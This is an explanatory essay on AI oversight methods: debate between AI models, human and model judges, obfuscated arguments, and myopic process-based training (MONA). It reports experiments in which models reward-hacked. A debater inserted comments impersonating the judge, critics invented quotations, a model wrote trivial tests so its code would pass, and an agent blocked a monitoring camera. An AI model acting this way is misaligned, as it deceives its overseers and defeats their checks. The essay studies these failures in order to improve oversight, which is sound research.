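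Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. Few people can work out whether Santa Fe will have a solar eclipse on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day can see whether the astronomers were right. A track record is a series of results, so relying on one is again judging by outcomes, with all the limits of that method.

A cautious judge might refuse to be swayed by anything she can't verify. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) considers the extreme case, in which judges decide only when one side has given positive proof. Such judges would be hard to fool, but would give up some of the power that debate has in theory.

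### Do people follow the reasons?

Experiments on reasoning puzzles suggest that people can often tell a good argument from a bad one, at least when the answer is demonstrable. In *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014) used a puzzle about three people. Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick isn't. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? Most people say it's impossible to tell, because they don't know whether Linda is married. But the answer is yes either way. If Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, who isn't. If she isn't married, Paul, who is, is looking at her.

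Trouche and colleagues showed each participant a short printed argument against the answer they had given. An earlier participant had written the argument, and it contained no signs of confidence or authority. Of the 166 people who had given the usual wrong answer, 39% changed their minds, while none of the 19 who had been right did. In a version with arguments picked at random, 49% of those who were wrong changed their minds, and again nobody who was right did. People who had been very sure of their wrong answer were no harder to convince than the rest.

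Trouche and colleagues also tested whether the argument had persuaded people by its wording alone. They changed the question to whether a married person was looking at another married person. The correct answer is now that nobody can tell, and the argument that had been so convincing is invalid. They showed the invalid argument to 26 people who had the correct answer, alongside an argument for that answer, and only one person changed her mind, so wording alone can't explain the earlier success.

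When students discussed the original puzzle in groups, the share with the right answer rose from 22% to 63%. All eleven groups that had at least one member who had solved it alone adopted the right answer, although in four of them the most confident member had been wrong. Claidière, Trouche and Mercier, in *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, found that the correct answer to a counterintuitive problem spread through large groups when people could argue, but spread little or not at all when they could only show each other their answers. Mercier, Trouche and colleagues, in *Experts and laymen grossly underestimate the benefits of argumentation for reasoning*, report that even specialists underestimate how much discussion helps.

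One of the puzzles that Trouche and colleagues gave to ten-year-olds went differently. A collector buys a stamp for €60, sells it for €70, buys it back for €80 and sells it for €90. He makes €20, but many children say €10 because they think buying it back at a higher price cancels his first profit. Thirteen groups included a child who had the right answer for the right reason, but only eight of those groups adopted that answer. Confidence mattered much more here. Trouche and colleagues suggest that children who could work out the right answer had trouble explaining why €10 was wrong. An honest debater could have the same trouble with an opponent's argument.

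These puzzles are also much easier to judge than an AI's work. Each has a short proof that most adults can follow, and the people who wrote the bad arguments believed them and weren't trying to deceive anyone. The results therefore support listening to arguments the judge can check, but they don't show how she would fare against a skilled persuader on a subject she doesn't understand.

Even on these puzzles, students who agreed with the right answer didn't always understand it. After their discussions, 55 students had the right answer, but only 31 could then solve two new problems of the same kind on their own. A similar test would work at the clinic. After hearing why the booking rule fails, the manager could try to name the patients whom a different rule would shut out, such as one that takes bookings only through a phone app.

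## Debate: the judge hears an opponent as well

After reading the agent's memo, the clinic's manager could hear from a second AI that is rewarded only if she rejects the booking rule. Debate is a procedure based on this idea. One AI, often called Alice, answers a question. Another, Bob, critiques her answer, and in longer versions Alice writes a rebuttal. The judge reads the exchange and accepts or rejects the answer.

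In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) asked a judge model for eight separate verdicts on each exchange between two AIs, Alice and Bob. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model's verdicts serve as rewards.) Each AI's reward was the share of verdicts in its favour, so if six favoured Alice, she earned 0.75 and Bob earned 0.25. Bob could therefore gain only by taking verdicts from Alice. The hope is that his easiest way to do this is to point out a real mistake.

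Researchers find out what Bob adds by comparing debate with consultancy, in which Alice answers and then defends her answer unopposed. If they remove her defence too, the judge sees only the task and the answer, much like an outcome-only judge. One-sided advocacy can leave a judge worse off than hearing no argument, so debate can beat consultancy and still do no better than showing the judge only the answer.

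It also matters who chooses the consultant's answer. Many experiments assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time, which forces it to mislead. In *open consultancy*, the AI defends the answer it chose, which makes the comparison with debate fairer.

### Debaters with a text the judge can't see

The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes early experiments in which a judge had to answer a question about a short story of 5,000 to 8,000 words that only the debaters had read. The debaters could show the judge certified quotations, so neither could invent a passage. A judge who guessed would be right half the time.

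In this setting, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* found in 2023 that debate worked with skilled human debaters but not with GPT-4. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debates between stronger language models helped weaker judges, and helped them more when the debaters became more persuasive. But the advantage shrank when the judge could also read the passage. Elasky and colleagues take this as a sign that some of the benefit came from finding evidence rather than checking it. Another 2024 study, led by Zachary Kenton, tested debate on mathematics, code and logic problems that the judge could see in full, and found smaller gains over consultancy.

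These results are most relevant to a judge who has not read the record, such as a clinic manager who has never opened the agent's log but can confirm what the debaters quote from it.

### A critic of work the judge can see

Elasky and colleagues studied a harder case for debate, in which the judge sees the whole problem and answer. A proposer wrote a program or solved a puzzle. A critic, a copy of the same model, chose whether to agree with the proposer and argued for its view. A weaker model then judged the answer.

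Elasky and colleagues scored the formats by *macro-F1* because some formats make judges agree with the proposer more often. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and macro-F1 is the average of the F1 for correct answers and the F1 for wrong ones. If a proposer is right 60.8% of the time, a judge that accepts every answer has an accuracy of 60.8% but a macro-F1 of only 0.378.

In June 2026, Elasky and colleagues added mathematics to their results:

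| Task | Debaters / judge | Answer only | Consultancy | Answer and one critique | Full debate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
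| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

In three of the five code and logic pairings, debate beat consultancy by 14 to 16 points and the bare answer by 15 to 19. The judges in those pairings accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected correct answers about as often as before. In the other two pairings, debate made no real difference.

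In mathematics, all three judges did 7 to 11 points worse after hearing a one-sided defence (consultancy) than when given just the answer. Debate clearly beat consultancy in two of the three pairings, but for gpt-oss it only brought the judge back to its level with the answer alone. Only the larger Qwen judge did better with debate than with the answer alone.

The size of debate's gains over consultancy depends on the metric and the judge's prompt. Julian, a commenter on the work, objected that F1 could favour debate simply because its verdicts are more evenly balanced. Elasky and colleagues replied with plain accuracy figures, in which debate led by about 11 points in both logic pairings and by 7.6 points for the larger Qwen models on code. They had also found that a simpler judge prompt cut the macro-F1 gain for those Qwen models from 14.0 points to 7.3, mostly because the consultancy judge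 improved.

### Checking a critique or taking its word

One of the programming problems is to build a rooted tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to s. A node's subtree is the node and everything below it. The proposer's program rejected a request as impossible only if s was less than n. Without a critic, the judge retraced the sample cases, which worked, and accepted the program.

The critic pointed out that the true minimum is higher. The root's subtree contains all n nodes, and each of the other n − 1 nodes has a subtree of at least one, so the sum is at least

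n + (n − 1) = 2n − 1.

With three nodes, the minimum is 5, so a request for n = 3 and s = 3 is impossible. The program accepts it because 3 is not less than 3. Elasky and colleagues report that the judge worked out the minimum again, traced this case and rejected the program, though it could not write a correct program itself.

A judge may reject a correct objection. In another problem, gpt-oss-120B wrote code that worked for n ≥ 1 but failed at n = 0, and the critic's objection correctly identified the failure. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, drew up a table of checks in which the code handled n = 0 as a special case, although the code contained no such case. It then dismissed the objection with high confidence.

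Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling correct answers from wrong ones and the judge verified the critic's claims instead of treating them as testimony. In every pairing, the debaters were better at checking answers than at producing them, so that advantage alone was not enough. Where debate failed, the critic classified answers no better than the judge did alone, and the judge checked less once a critic had spoken. In a review of correct verdicts by gpt-oss-20B, the share in which it did its own checking fell from 82% under consultancy to 31% under debate.

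Even the stronger judges may have checked less than they appeared to. The larger Qwen judge had a recall of 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. Part of this drop must come from harder problems, on which critics make more mistakes. Still, Elasky and colleagues concluded that the judges were probably "just rubber stamping" the critic, although the prompt had told them to verify. If so, much of the benefit came from access to a better classifier, and a developer might get that part of the benefit by asking the critic for a one-word verdict.

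Rebuttals added nothing measurable. In the three successful code and logic pairings, judges gave the same verdict with and without them 94% to 99% of the time. The same commenter argued that, because the critic was free to agree, the setup was a "scaffolded grader" rather than adversarial debate. The experiment doesn't show what critics do when they are rewarded more for objecting, or what either side learns from being rewarded for winning.

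### Training the debaters

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on the judge's verdicts. The model played both Alice and Bob on mathematics problems similar to those in a well-known American school competition, and its private reasoning stayed hidden from the opponent and the judge. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not learn during the experiment. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure accuracy, except in one comparison run that rewarded Alice for matching them.

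| What determined Alice's reward | Peak accuracy on problems outside the training set |
| --- | --- |
| A judge that read only Alice's solution | 72.6% |
| A judge that also read Bob's critique | 74.7% |
| The true answer | 77.3% |

Debate thus closed about 45% of the gap between one-sided judging and the true answer. The gain was modest, at two percentage points, and the comparison rests on only three one-sided runs, four debate runs and one run with true answers.

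The larger difference appeared after the peak. Under one-sided judging, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. She had learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or Bob, and these appeared in about 90% of her responses by 30% of the way through training and in almost all of them by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With debate, the judge's verdicts tracked correctness for much longer, and Alice's accuracy stayed close to its peak. A developer without an answer key can't see when accuracy starts to fall, so the two-point difference understates the benefit of a method that stays near its peak.

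Keeping Bob honest was harder. In early runs without a word limit, his critiques grew longer, and he soon won almost every exchange because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues then penalised critiques over a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, which kept the game balanced. Even 150 words may be too few to explain a subtle error, but the researchers think that without some such restriction, debate training will by default produce debaters that exploit the judge.

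Bob also learned to quibble, for instance about whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. His usual prompt told him to confirm correct solutions, and early in training he often did. By the end he rarely conceded, because objecting earned him more reward. Training also overrode Alice's instructions when the researchers told her to give wrong answers, and she reached a similar peak accuracy.

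To test a weaker judge, they stopped the judge from reasoning and limited it to fewer than fifty words. Bob began to invent quotations and to claim falsely that Alice had misread the problem, and the judge often believed him. When Alice could give a rebuttal, the weakened judge stayed accurate for longer, and Alice's accuracy nearly matched her accuracy with the ordinary judge and no rebuttal. Elasky and colleagues probably saw no benefit from rebuttals partly because their critics had not been taught to bluff.

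An honest critic may know the truth and still fail to convince the judge. In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues used the answer key to train Bob. He learned to classify Alice's solutions well when they rewarded him for doing so correctly, but he improved only slowly when they rewarded him for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. The judge may have been too hard to persuade, or its verdicts too noisy to learn from. Showing that a step was wrong also wasn't enough to decide the verdict, which concerned only the final answer.

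Training with a judge's rewards also left a smaller gap between Alice's scores on the problems she had trained on and her scores on new ones. With true-answer rewards, that gap was large. Kenton and colleagues don't fully understand the difference, but after a run on a smaller set of problems they suggested that a trick that fools the judge works on almost any question, whereas mathematical skill is more specific. The smaller gap may therefore partly reflect how well cheating generalises.

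Kenton and colleagues contrast their result with a concurrent 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues, who also used mathematics problems and a weaker judge. The proposer's accuracy rose in that experiment too, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections, and exploitation of the judge got worse over training. Kenton and colleagues point out that Wells and colleagues used easier problems, which their model could mostly solve and judge from the start, and limited the length of its reasoning to leave room for improvement. That may explain some of the difference. But Kenton's own critics also exploited the judge until the word limit stopped them, so the two results are more similar than they first appear.

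Researchers also disagree about whether Bob needs training. Kenton and colleagues found in preliminary runs that critics that did not learn alongside Alice gave no improvement over one-sided judging. They cite Gould and colleagues, who imitated training by choosing the best of many samples and found that a critic helped but that optimising it added little.

### People as judges

Experiments with people mostly favour debate over consultancy. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, judge whether specific claims were true, such as that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. Over 448 sessions of each kind, accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy.

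The overall change under consultancy was small because large shifts in both directions offset each other. About half of the judges who started out right gave up their correct answer when the consultant argued for the wrong one, and three-quarters of those who started out wrong switched to the correct answer when the consultant argued for it. Many people thus followed the consultant whether it was right or wrong. Debate protected correct beliefs better, at least among people with mainstream views, who went from right to wrong in 8.6% of debate sessions and 22.9% of consultancy sessions. For sceptics, debate's advantage in final accuracy was only 4.7 points, which could be chance.

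In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro and colleagues report a larger study, with 507 people across five experiments. They chose scientific and technological topics that few people know well, and arranged for about half the judges to start with a false general belief. For example, someone who thinks that supersonic airliners never existed will probably misjudge a claim about how the United States regulated them. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each specific claim in turns of at most 100 words.

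Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate and fell from 51.25% to 48.75% with consultancy. However, the people who read debates happened to start ten points lower, so they had more room to improve, and their final accuracy was not far above the 50% that guessing would give. Judgments made after a debate with a confidence of 85 or more out of 100 were 75% accurate, but they made up little more than a quarter of the total. The accuracy of several people's combined verdicts, weighted by confidence, rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it.

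The results for model judges were mixed. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though this could be chance, and the small model Gemma-3-4B's dropped from 72.3% to 47.5%. Rahman and colleagues had been more optimistic, because models told to imitate particular people reached 78.5% accuracy, higher than that of their human judges. A developer who wants to replace human judges with a model would have to test that specific model.

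In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) asked whether rhetoric could sway people even when an opponent could answer it. They wrote debates about detective stories in which one side accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. They then rewrote one side's speeches to exploit a known bias, adding jargon, padding, logical fallacies, or an early framing for readers to anchor on. The other side's speeches stayed the same. Each of 369 people read one debate and said who they thought was guilty.

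The rhetoric moved verdicts by an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it, with a 95% interval of 2.9 to 14.2. Switching the rhetoric from one side to the other therefore changed a side's share of the verdicts by about 17 points, twice that average. It helped both the side accusing the culprit and the side accusing the innocent suspect, so the judge was responding to style rather than truth. None of the four techniques had a statistically significant effect on its own.

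Liu and colleagues kept only rewritten debates that swayed at least one of six model judges and pushed none the other way, so the effect of ordinary rhetoric may be smaller. The opponent also could not adapt its speeches to the manipulation. A debater that could say "my opponent's longest paragraph contains no evidence" might have reduced the effect. Only 30% of participants could identify which side had used the rhetoric, and those who did were less likely to believe that side.

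Judges were right 63% of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 41% when the accuser spoke second. This difference is larger than the effect of the rhetoric, but some of it may come from the stories themselves, because there were only four and the same side always spoke first in each. Judges who explained their verdict in terms of physical evidence were right 77% of the time, and the others 46%. That fits Elasky's tree example, where the judge did best with something definite to check.

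### Errors that neither debater can find

Better judges would remove many of these failures, but not all. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described a way for a dishonest debater to win even if the judge makes no mistakes. They had been running debates between people on physics questions and closing loopholes as they found them. For example, a debater might use an ambiguous phrase early and later choose whichever meaning suited the argument. To prevent this, Barnes and Christiano let the opponent question a copy of the debater that didn't know how the debate had continued. They found no such remedy for what they called *obfuscated arguments*.

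A simple example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number built to be hard to factor. A fast test shows that it isn't prime without revealing any factors. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that the number is prime. A number that isn't prime has a factor between 2 and its square root, so the dishonest debater splits that range in two and claims that neither part contains a factor. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false, but to say which, it would have to make progress towards factoring the number. If the dishonest debater keeps splitting the range, the honest debater would have to factor the number completely.

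In the earlier debate about counting primes, Bob could always point to the half with the wrong count. The PSPACE result assumes that he can do this every time, but real debaters have limited computing power, so a liar can build an argument whose flaw Bob can't find.

The problem also arises outside number theory, and Barnes and Christiano give a general recipe for it. The dishonest debater picks a claim that is probably true if its answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if its answer is wrong. The claim must be substantial enough to support the answer if the judge accepts it. After many such steps, a debater with a wrong answer has several false premises that sound like ordinary ones, and neither side knows which ones are false.

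The judge can't reject every long argument in which nobody has found a flaw, because honest arguments can also be long and have no known flaw. When a critic says that a 1,000-step argument must contain a mistake somewhere, the critic may be honestly describing an argument with one false step or dishonestly attacking a correct one. If one step is false and the judge checks 50 at random, she has only a 5% chance of finding it. To be sure, she would have to read the whole argument, which debate was supposed to spare her. Barnes and Christiano add that experts often have good reason to be 90% confident in a conclusion without being able to write down an argument that a layperson could check.

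*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) sets out how a developer might argue that a system trained by debate is safe. One of the requirements it lists is a protocol free of obfuscated arguments.

### An opponent who gives probabilities

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), Bob only has to say how likely each step is to be true, and no longer has to find the false one.

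Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into a few subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability for each subclaim and each combination of them. Alice then tries to show that these estimates are inconsistent with the probability Bob gave to the larger claim. She says whether that probability was too high, too low or about right, and gains points if she is correct or loses points if she is wrong. She then picks one subclaim to break down, and the process repeats. In the last round, a person judges a claim small enough to check, and Alice gains or loses points depending on how Bob's estimate compares with that judgment. In every round, Bob loses any points that Alice gains.

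With RSA-2048, Bob can say that the number has zero chance of being prime, that each of the two parts of the range has a 50% chance of being free of factors, and that exactly one of them is. These estimates are consistent. To earn points, Alice would have to know which 50% estimate is too high, but she can't locate the factor any better than Bob can, so her guesses are right half the time and earn nothing on average.

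Bob may lie about an honest Alice's claim and then spread the lie over the subclaims, so that he is only slightly wrong about each. To counter this, the points increase each round. Bob must eventually contradict his earlier estimates or face the human judge, and Alice then gains more than she has lost.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove both halves of this. Against any Bob, an honest Alice can expect a reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the depth of the argument and ρ measures how fragile it is. Against any Alice, some Bob can hold her expected reward to at most

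P(Alice's answer is right) / ρ^(d+1) + η,

where η is an error that Bob can reduce by computing more. An Alice who is often wrong therefore earns less than an honest one.

### What the guarantee assumes

For an honest Alice to win, her argument must be *stable*. Suppose some process changes the truth of each subclaim with probability at most ε. The argument is ρ-stable if the conclusion then changes with probability at most ρ·ε.

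For example, suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug found that it works, and Alice claims that most studies support it. Someone would have to discredit a quarter of the favourable studies to remove that majority. If they pick the quarter at random, each favourable study changes with probability 1/4 and the majority always disappears, so ρ = 4. Now suppose a proof has 1,000 steps that must all be correct. Making one random step wrong changes each step with probability 1/1,000 but always invalidates the proof, so ρ = 1,000.

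Alice can make an argument more stable by supplying independent evidence. If she has written a large program, she can add enough tests that the argument for it still holds if any one of them is in doubt. When no stable argument exists, the protocol rejects her claim even if it is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this the safe way to fail, since the protocol can't distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones.

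Alice must also know the answer to every subclaim she might have to defend. Bob needs access to the same abilities as Alice, and the computation he needs grows with a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims at each step. That factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. The reward guaranteed to an honest Alice also shrinks as arguments get deeper. With ρ = 4 and a depth of 5, it is only 1/4,096, and Bob's error has to be even smaller.

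An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem. The July 2026 revision fixes the error with a different definition of stability. The paper's three newest authors found both the error and the solution.

Barnes, who had helped identify the original problem, admired the mathematics but did not think it should change many minds about obfuscation. In a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a plain account of the work, she said the protocol doesn't solve the examples she and Christiano had started from. They wanted to distinguish long, fragile honest arguments from dishonest ones that look similar, and the protocol rejects both. She thought obfuscation might still prove rare in practice, either because obfuscated arguments are hard to construct or because most of what debaters know has a short, stable justification. Irving agreed that this needs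 experiments.

An early experiment, described in *When Debate Fails*, was discouraging. Guan and Hou trained language models in the prover-estimator game on long reasoning tasks with checkable answers. They report misaligned incentives even though they had carefully matched the rewards to the theory.

The guarantee also depends on the person who judges the final small claim. Another commenter, Charlie Steiner, asked what would happen if people consistently rated cheerful claims more probable than gloomy ones. Alice could choose subclaims to suit that bias, and Bob would have to contradict either the judge or himself. Irving replied that some protocols may withstand some kinds of systematic error, but he called the problem a big issue. His example was safety research done by AI, which many organisations plan to supervise with methods like this. The people judging that research will want to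 believe that a new safety scheme works.

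## Process-based oversight: the judge approves steps before their consequences

Debaters usually argue about finished work, but in process-based oversight the judge scores each step before its consequences, and nothing that happens afterwards changes the score. The clinic's manager would score the booking rule on the day the agent proposed it, and the agent would get no extra reward when the average wait fell three months later.

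### Why Ought wanted to supervise the process

People often trust work before they have seen its results. Ought gives the example of the James Webb Space Telescope, which engineers expected to work because they understood its modules and the plan for deploying it. Archaeologists can't observe when the first stone tools were made, so they date the layer of sediment around them, using minerals that preserve the direction of the earth's magnetic field when the layer formed.

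Ought wanted to build AI systems on the same principle, by dividing a long task into short ones that each make sense on their own. For example, someone wondering whether iron supplements would help her could first decide what benefit she hopes for, then search for studies, keep the randomised trials that have a low risk of bias and involve people like her, and summarise those. A person can demonstrate or grade each of these tasks without waiting to see what the supplements do.

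One of Ought's reasons for favoring process-based oversight is that long-range work such as policy doesn't produce timely results. Data are much easier to gather on short tasks, which for Ought include holding people's attention and persuading them in brief conversations. If developers train only on results, AI may become very good at persuasion well before it is much use for long-term policy.

Ought also favors process-based oversight because it thinks AI systems will learn to game measures of outcomes. Developers can't specify a long-term goal such as avoiding every side effect that people would dislike if they understood it, so they use imperfect substitutes. Ought expects that a capable system will eventually compromise a sensor or corrupt an institution if that raises its score more easily than doing the work.

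Ought admits that developers face strong pressure to train on results instead. Training a whole system this way nearly always improves the metric the developer tracks, but it changes the parts until none makes sense on its own. In computer vision and language processing, systems trained on results replaced more structured ones and performed much better. Some designs mix the two approaches. For example, WebGPT, which answers questions by searching the web, keeps stages that people designed but learns which search queries lead to highly rated answers.

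A commenter on Ought's post doubted that structured systems are easier to make safe. The commenter argued that people can probably predict a system's failures better if they know the outcome and environment it was trained on than if it is an equally capable program with thousands of lines of human-written code. They might therefore do better to spend their limited time specifying the outcome. That works only if they can think of what the specification leaves out. The clinic's manager could have predicted that the agent would lower the average wait, but not that it would do this by shutting patients out.

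### Training that ignores later rewards

In January 2025, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues turned the idea into a training method called MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval) and tested it at Google DeepMind. The AI is trained to maximize only the current step's score, which the judge sets by looking as far ahead as she can.

The method targets *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an AI earns an undeserved reward through two or more steps that only work together. In *single-step reward hacking*, one bad action earns a high reward by itself.

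Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action aᵢ in situation sᵢ that maximises

r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + E[γ·r(sᵢ₊₁, aᵢ₊₁) + γ²·r(sᵢ₊₂, aᵢ₊₂) + …],

where r is the reward for a step and γ, a number no greater than 1, sets how much later rewards count. MONA drops the later rewards and adds the judge's approval:

rᴵ(sᵢ, aᵢ) + rᴬ(sᵢ, aᵢ).

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward, and rᴬ is the judge's estimate of how much the step improves the prospects for the rest of the task.

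Suppose the clinic's agent first chooses how to measure waiting times and then changes the booking rule. The manager gives 0.8 to a measure that counts everyone who asks for an appointment, and 0.6 to one that counts only the people who get one. At the next step, the agent can earn 0.5 with the full measure but 1 with the narrow one, because shutting patients out improves the narrow measure's figures. Ordinary training with γ = 1 adds the rewards from both steps, so the narrow measure scores higher, at 1.6 against 1.3. MONA counts only the manager's score for the first step, so the full measure scores higher, at 0.8 against 0.6. This works even if the manager doesn't foresee the trick. But if the agent adds a persuasive note that raises her score for the narrow measure to 0.9, that measure scores higher under MONA too.

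Farquhar and colleagues prove the general point with a causal diagram. An agent has an incentive to control anything on a path from its action to a reward used in its training. In ordinary training, those paths run through every later situation and reward. Under MONA, they end at the current step's reward and approval, so the agent has no incentive to set up later rewards, though it still has an incentive to mislead whoever approves the current step.

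Scoring individual steps doesn't give this protection by itself, because developers who grade each step of a mathematical solution may still let later rewards count towards earlier steps. Farquhar and colleagues point out that an AI trained this way learns to follow a process that looks good and also leads to a high final score, so it can still learn bad strategies that nobody detects. They also advise making steps no larger than the judge can evaluate accurately. If the clinic's agent may redesign the whole booking system in one step, it can carry out the entire trick within that step.

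### An agent that writes its own tests

In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues trained the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash on 649 short Python problems and evaluated it on 500. The model first wrote ten tests for a problem and then wrote code to pass them. A fixed copy of Gemini 1.5 Flash scored whether each test was valid and correct, but not whether the tests together covered the problem. The code's reward was the share of the model's own tests it passed, minus a small penalty for length. The model could already program well, so the researchers prompted it to be a bad programmer, which left room for training to improve it.

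The researchers ran ordinary training and MONA ten times each, with the same scoring. The only difference was that in ordinary training, the reward for the code also counted towards the tests. After about 500 training steps, the ordinarily trained model was cheating blatantly. For a problem about sorting a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using the numbers 1 to 5 already in order, and its code returned the list unchanged, while the MONA model's code sorted it. Later in ordinary training, the model's code returned a constant. The ordinarily trained model earned higher rewards than the MONA model but did worse on high-quality tests that the researchers had held back.

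The models' tests differed before the cheating was obvious. One problem asked for code to capitalise the first and last letters of every word in a text. After 300 to 400 training steps, the ordinary model tested only single words and an empty string, while the MONA model also tested whole sentences. A judge who checked the tests one at a time would have seen little wrong with the single-word tests.

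The MONA model covered the problem better without being rewarded for doing so, because it had nothing to gain from easy tests. Passing them later added nothing to the reward for writing them. The model could still have cheated within one step, by writing code that recognises each test input and returns the expected answer. Farquhar and colleagues think such tricks are often easier to detect and prevent than tricks spread over several steps, though they offer this only as a pragmatic argument.

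### A camera that the agent can block

Another experiment uses a four-by-four grid. An agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 for each move. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in, so the agent is meant to deliver only one box. But if the agent first blocks the camera with one box, it can get both boxes into the hole.

The approval scores came from a program that already solved the task as intended. In some runs, Farquhar and colleagues added random noise to the scores to imitate a less reliable judge. Agents trained one step at a time did not learn to block the camera, but agents became more likely to block it as training took account of more future steps. When approval was noisy, agents needed training that took account of some future steps to do the task well. When MONA training started from an agent that always cheated, the agent stopped cheating.

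Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, took exact rates from the data that Farquhar and colleagues had released, and added a small experiment with an imperfect judge:

| Training | Cheats | Does the task as intended |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with perfect approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval (best run) | 0.0% | 11.9% |

Developers usually don't have a program that already solves their hard problem, so learned approval is closer to practice. To provide it, Heath trained simple classifiers to predict whether an action would lead to intended behaviour or to cheating. The resulting agent never cheated, but it also rarely did the task, so it had little opportunity to cheat. These runs lasted at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and Heath ran most configurations only once. Longer training might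 have produced a capable, honest agent or brought the cheating back.

### Approval that depends on results

MONA's protection can fail if the judge's approval depends on a step's actual consequences. Farquhar and colleagues saw this in an experiment in which an agent summarized each loan application and then made a decision from the summary. They tried scoring each summary by the quality of the decision that a frozen model (one no longer learning) made from it. The agent learned to write summaries that steered the frozen model, and the cheating that MONA had prevented came back, even though this test may seem more objective than someone's opinion of the summary.

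A judge can arrive at her approval in many ways. Farquhar and colleagues list six, roughly from the safest to the least safe:

| How the judge decides | What can go wrong |
| --- | --- |
| She predicts how she would finish the task herself after this step | She rejects steps that only the AI could build on |
| She predicts how useful the step will be if the AI carries on | She rejects good steps that she doesn't understand |
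| She asks a better forecaster, such as a prediction market | Traders may notice a hidden trick, expect it to earn a high reward and say nothing about it |
| She finishes the task herself in a simulator and scores the result | The step may nudge her into completing a trick without noticing |
| She lets the AI finish the task in a simulator | The AI can learn any trick that works in the simulator |
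| She waits for the real result | The method becomes ordinary training |

They expect that basing approval on a prediction of how useful the step will be, assuming the AI carries on, will often be the right choice. Their main experiments used this kind of approval. People can evaluate a plan more easily than they can produce one, so a judge can approve steps that she would not have thought of herself.

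This advice conflicts with the case for hindsight ratings, which protected shoppers from an assistant's false claims. If raters see what happened, an AI gains a reason to arrange what they will see. Farquhar and colleagues would keep ratings based on foresight and use other methods, such as scalable oversight, to counter tricks within a single step.

### Letting the AI explain its step

A judge who scores steps in advance can still hear the AI's arguments. Under MONA, the AI may explain why a step is a good idea before she decides. Farquhar and colleagues say that allowing explanations doesn't affect the basic case for the method, but can make single-step reward hacking more likely. An explanation may help the judge recognise a good step that she would otherwise reject, but training rewards whatever explanation raises her score, whether or not it is true.

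In *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"*, the alignment researcher Steven Byrnes expects explanations to become more elaborate during training, then subtly manipulative, and even false where the judge can't check them. He still accepts that the approach solves the narrow problem it addresses, because training never rewards an AI for gaining money or influence in the real world. He thinks it is much less dangerous for an AI to learn to make its proposals look better than they are. But he thinks an AI could acquire long-term goals anyway, since thinking about the future helps it predict what a judge will approve. Farquhar and colleagues also acknowledge that removing an incentive doesn't guarantee good behaviour.

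### Good steps that the judge can't recognise

In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. Its 37th move in the second game looked like a blunder to top players, who later recognized it as brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues accept that an AI trained with MONA would find such a move difficult, if not impossible, to learn. In Go, the program is rewarded for winning, which is exactly what the designers want, so a strange move that wins is a good move. When a reward doesn't fully capture what the designers want, a strategy that nobody understands may be brilliant or may exploit what the reward leaves out, and people may be unable to tell which.

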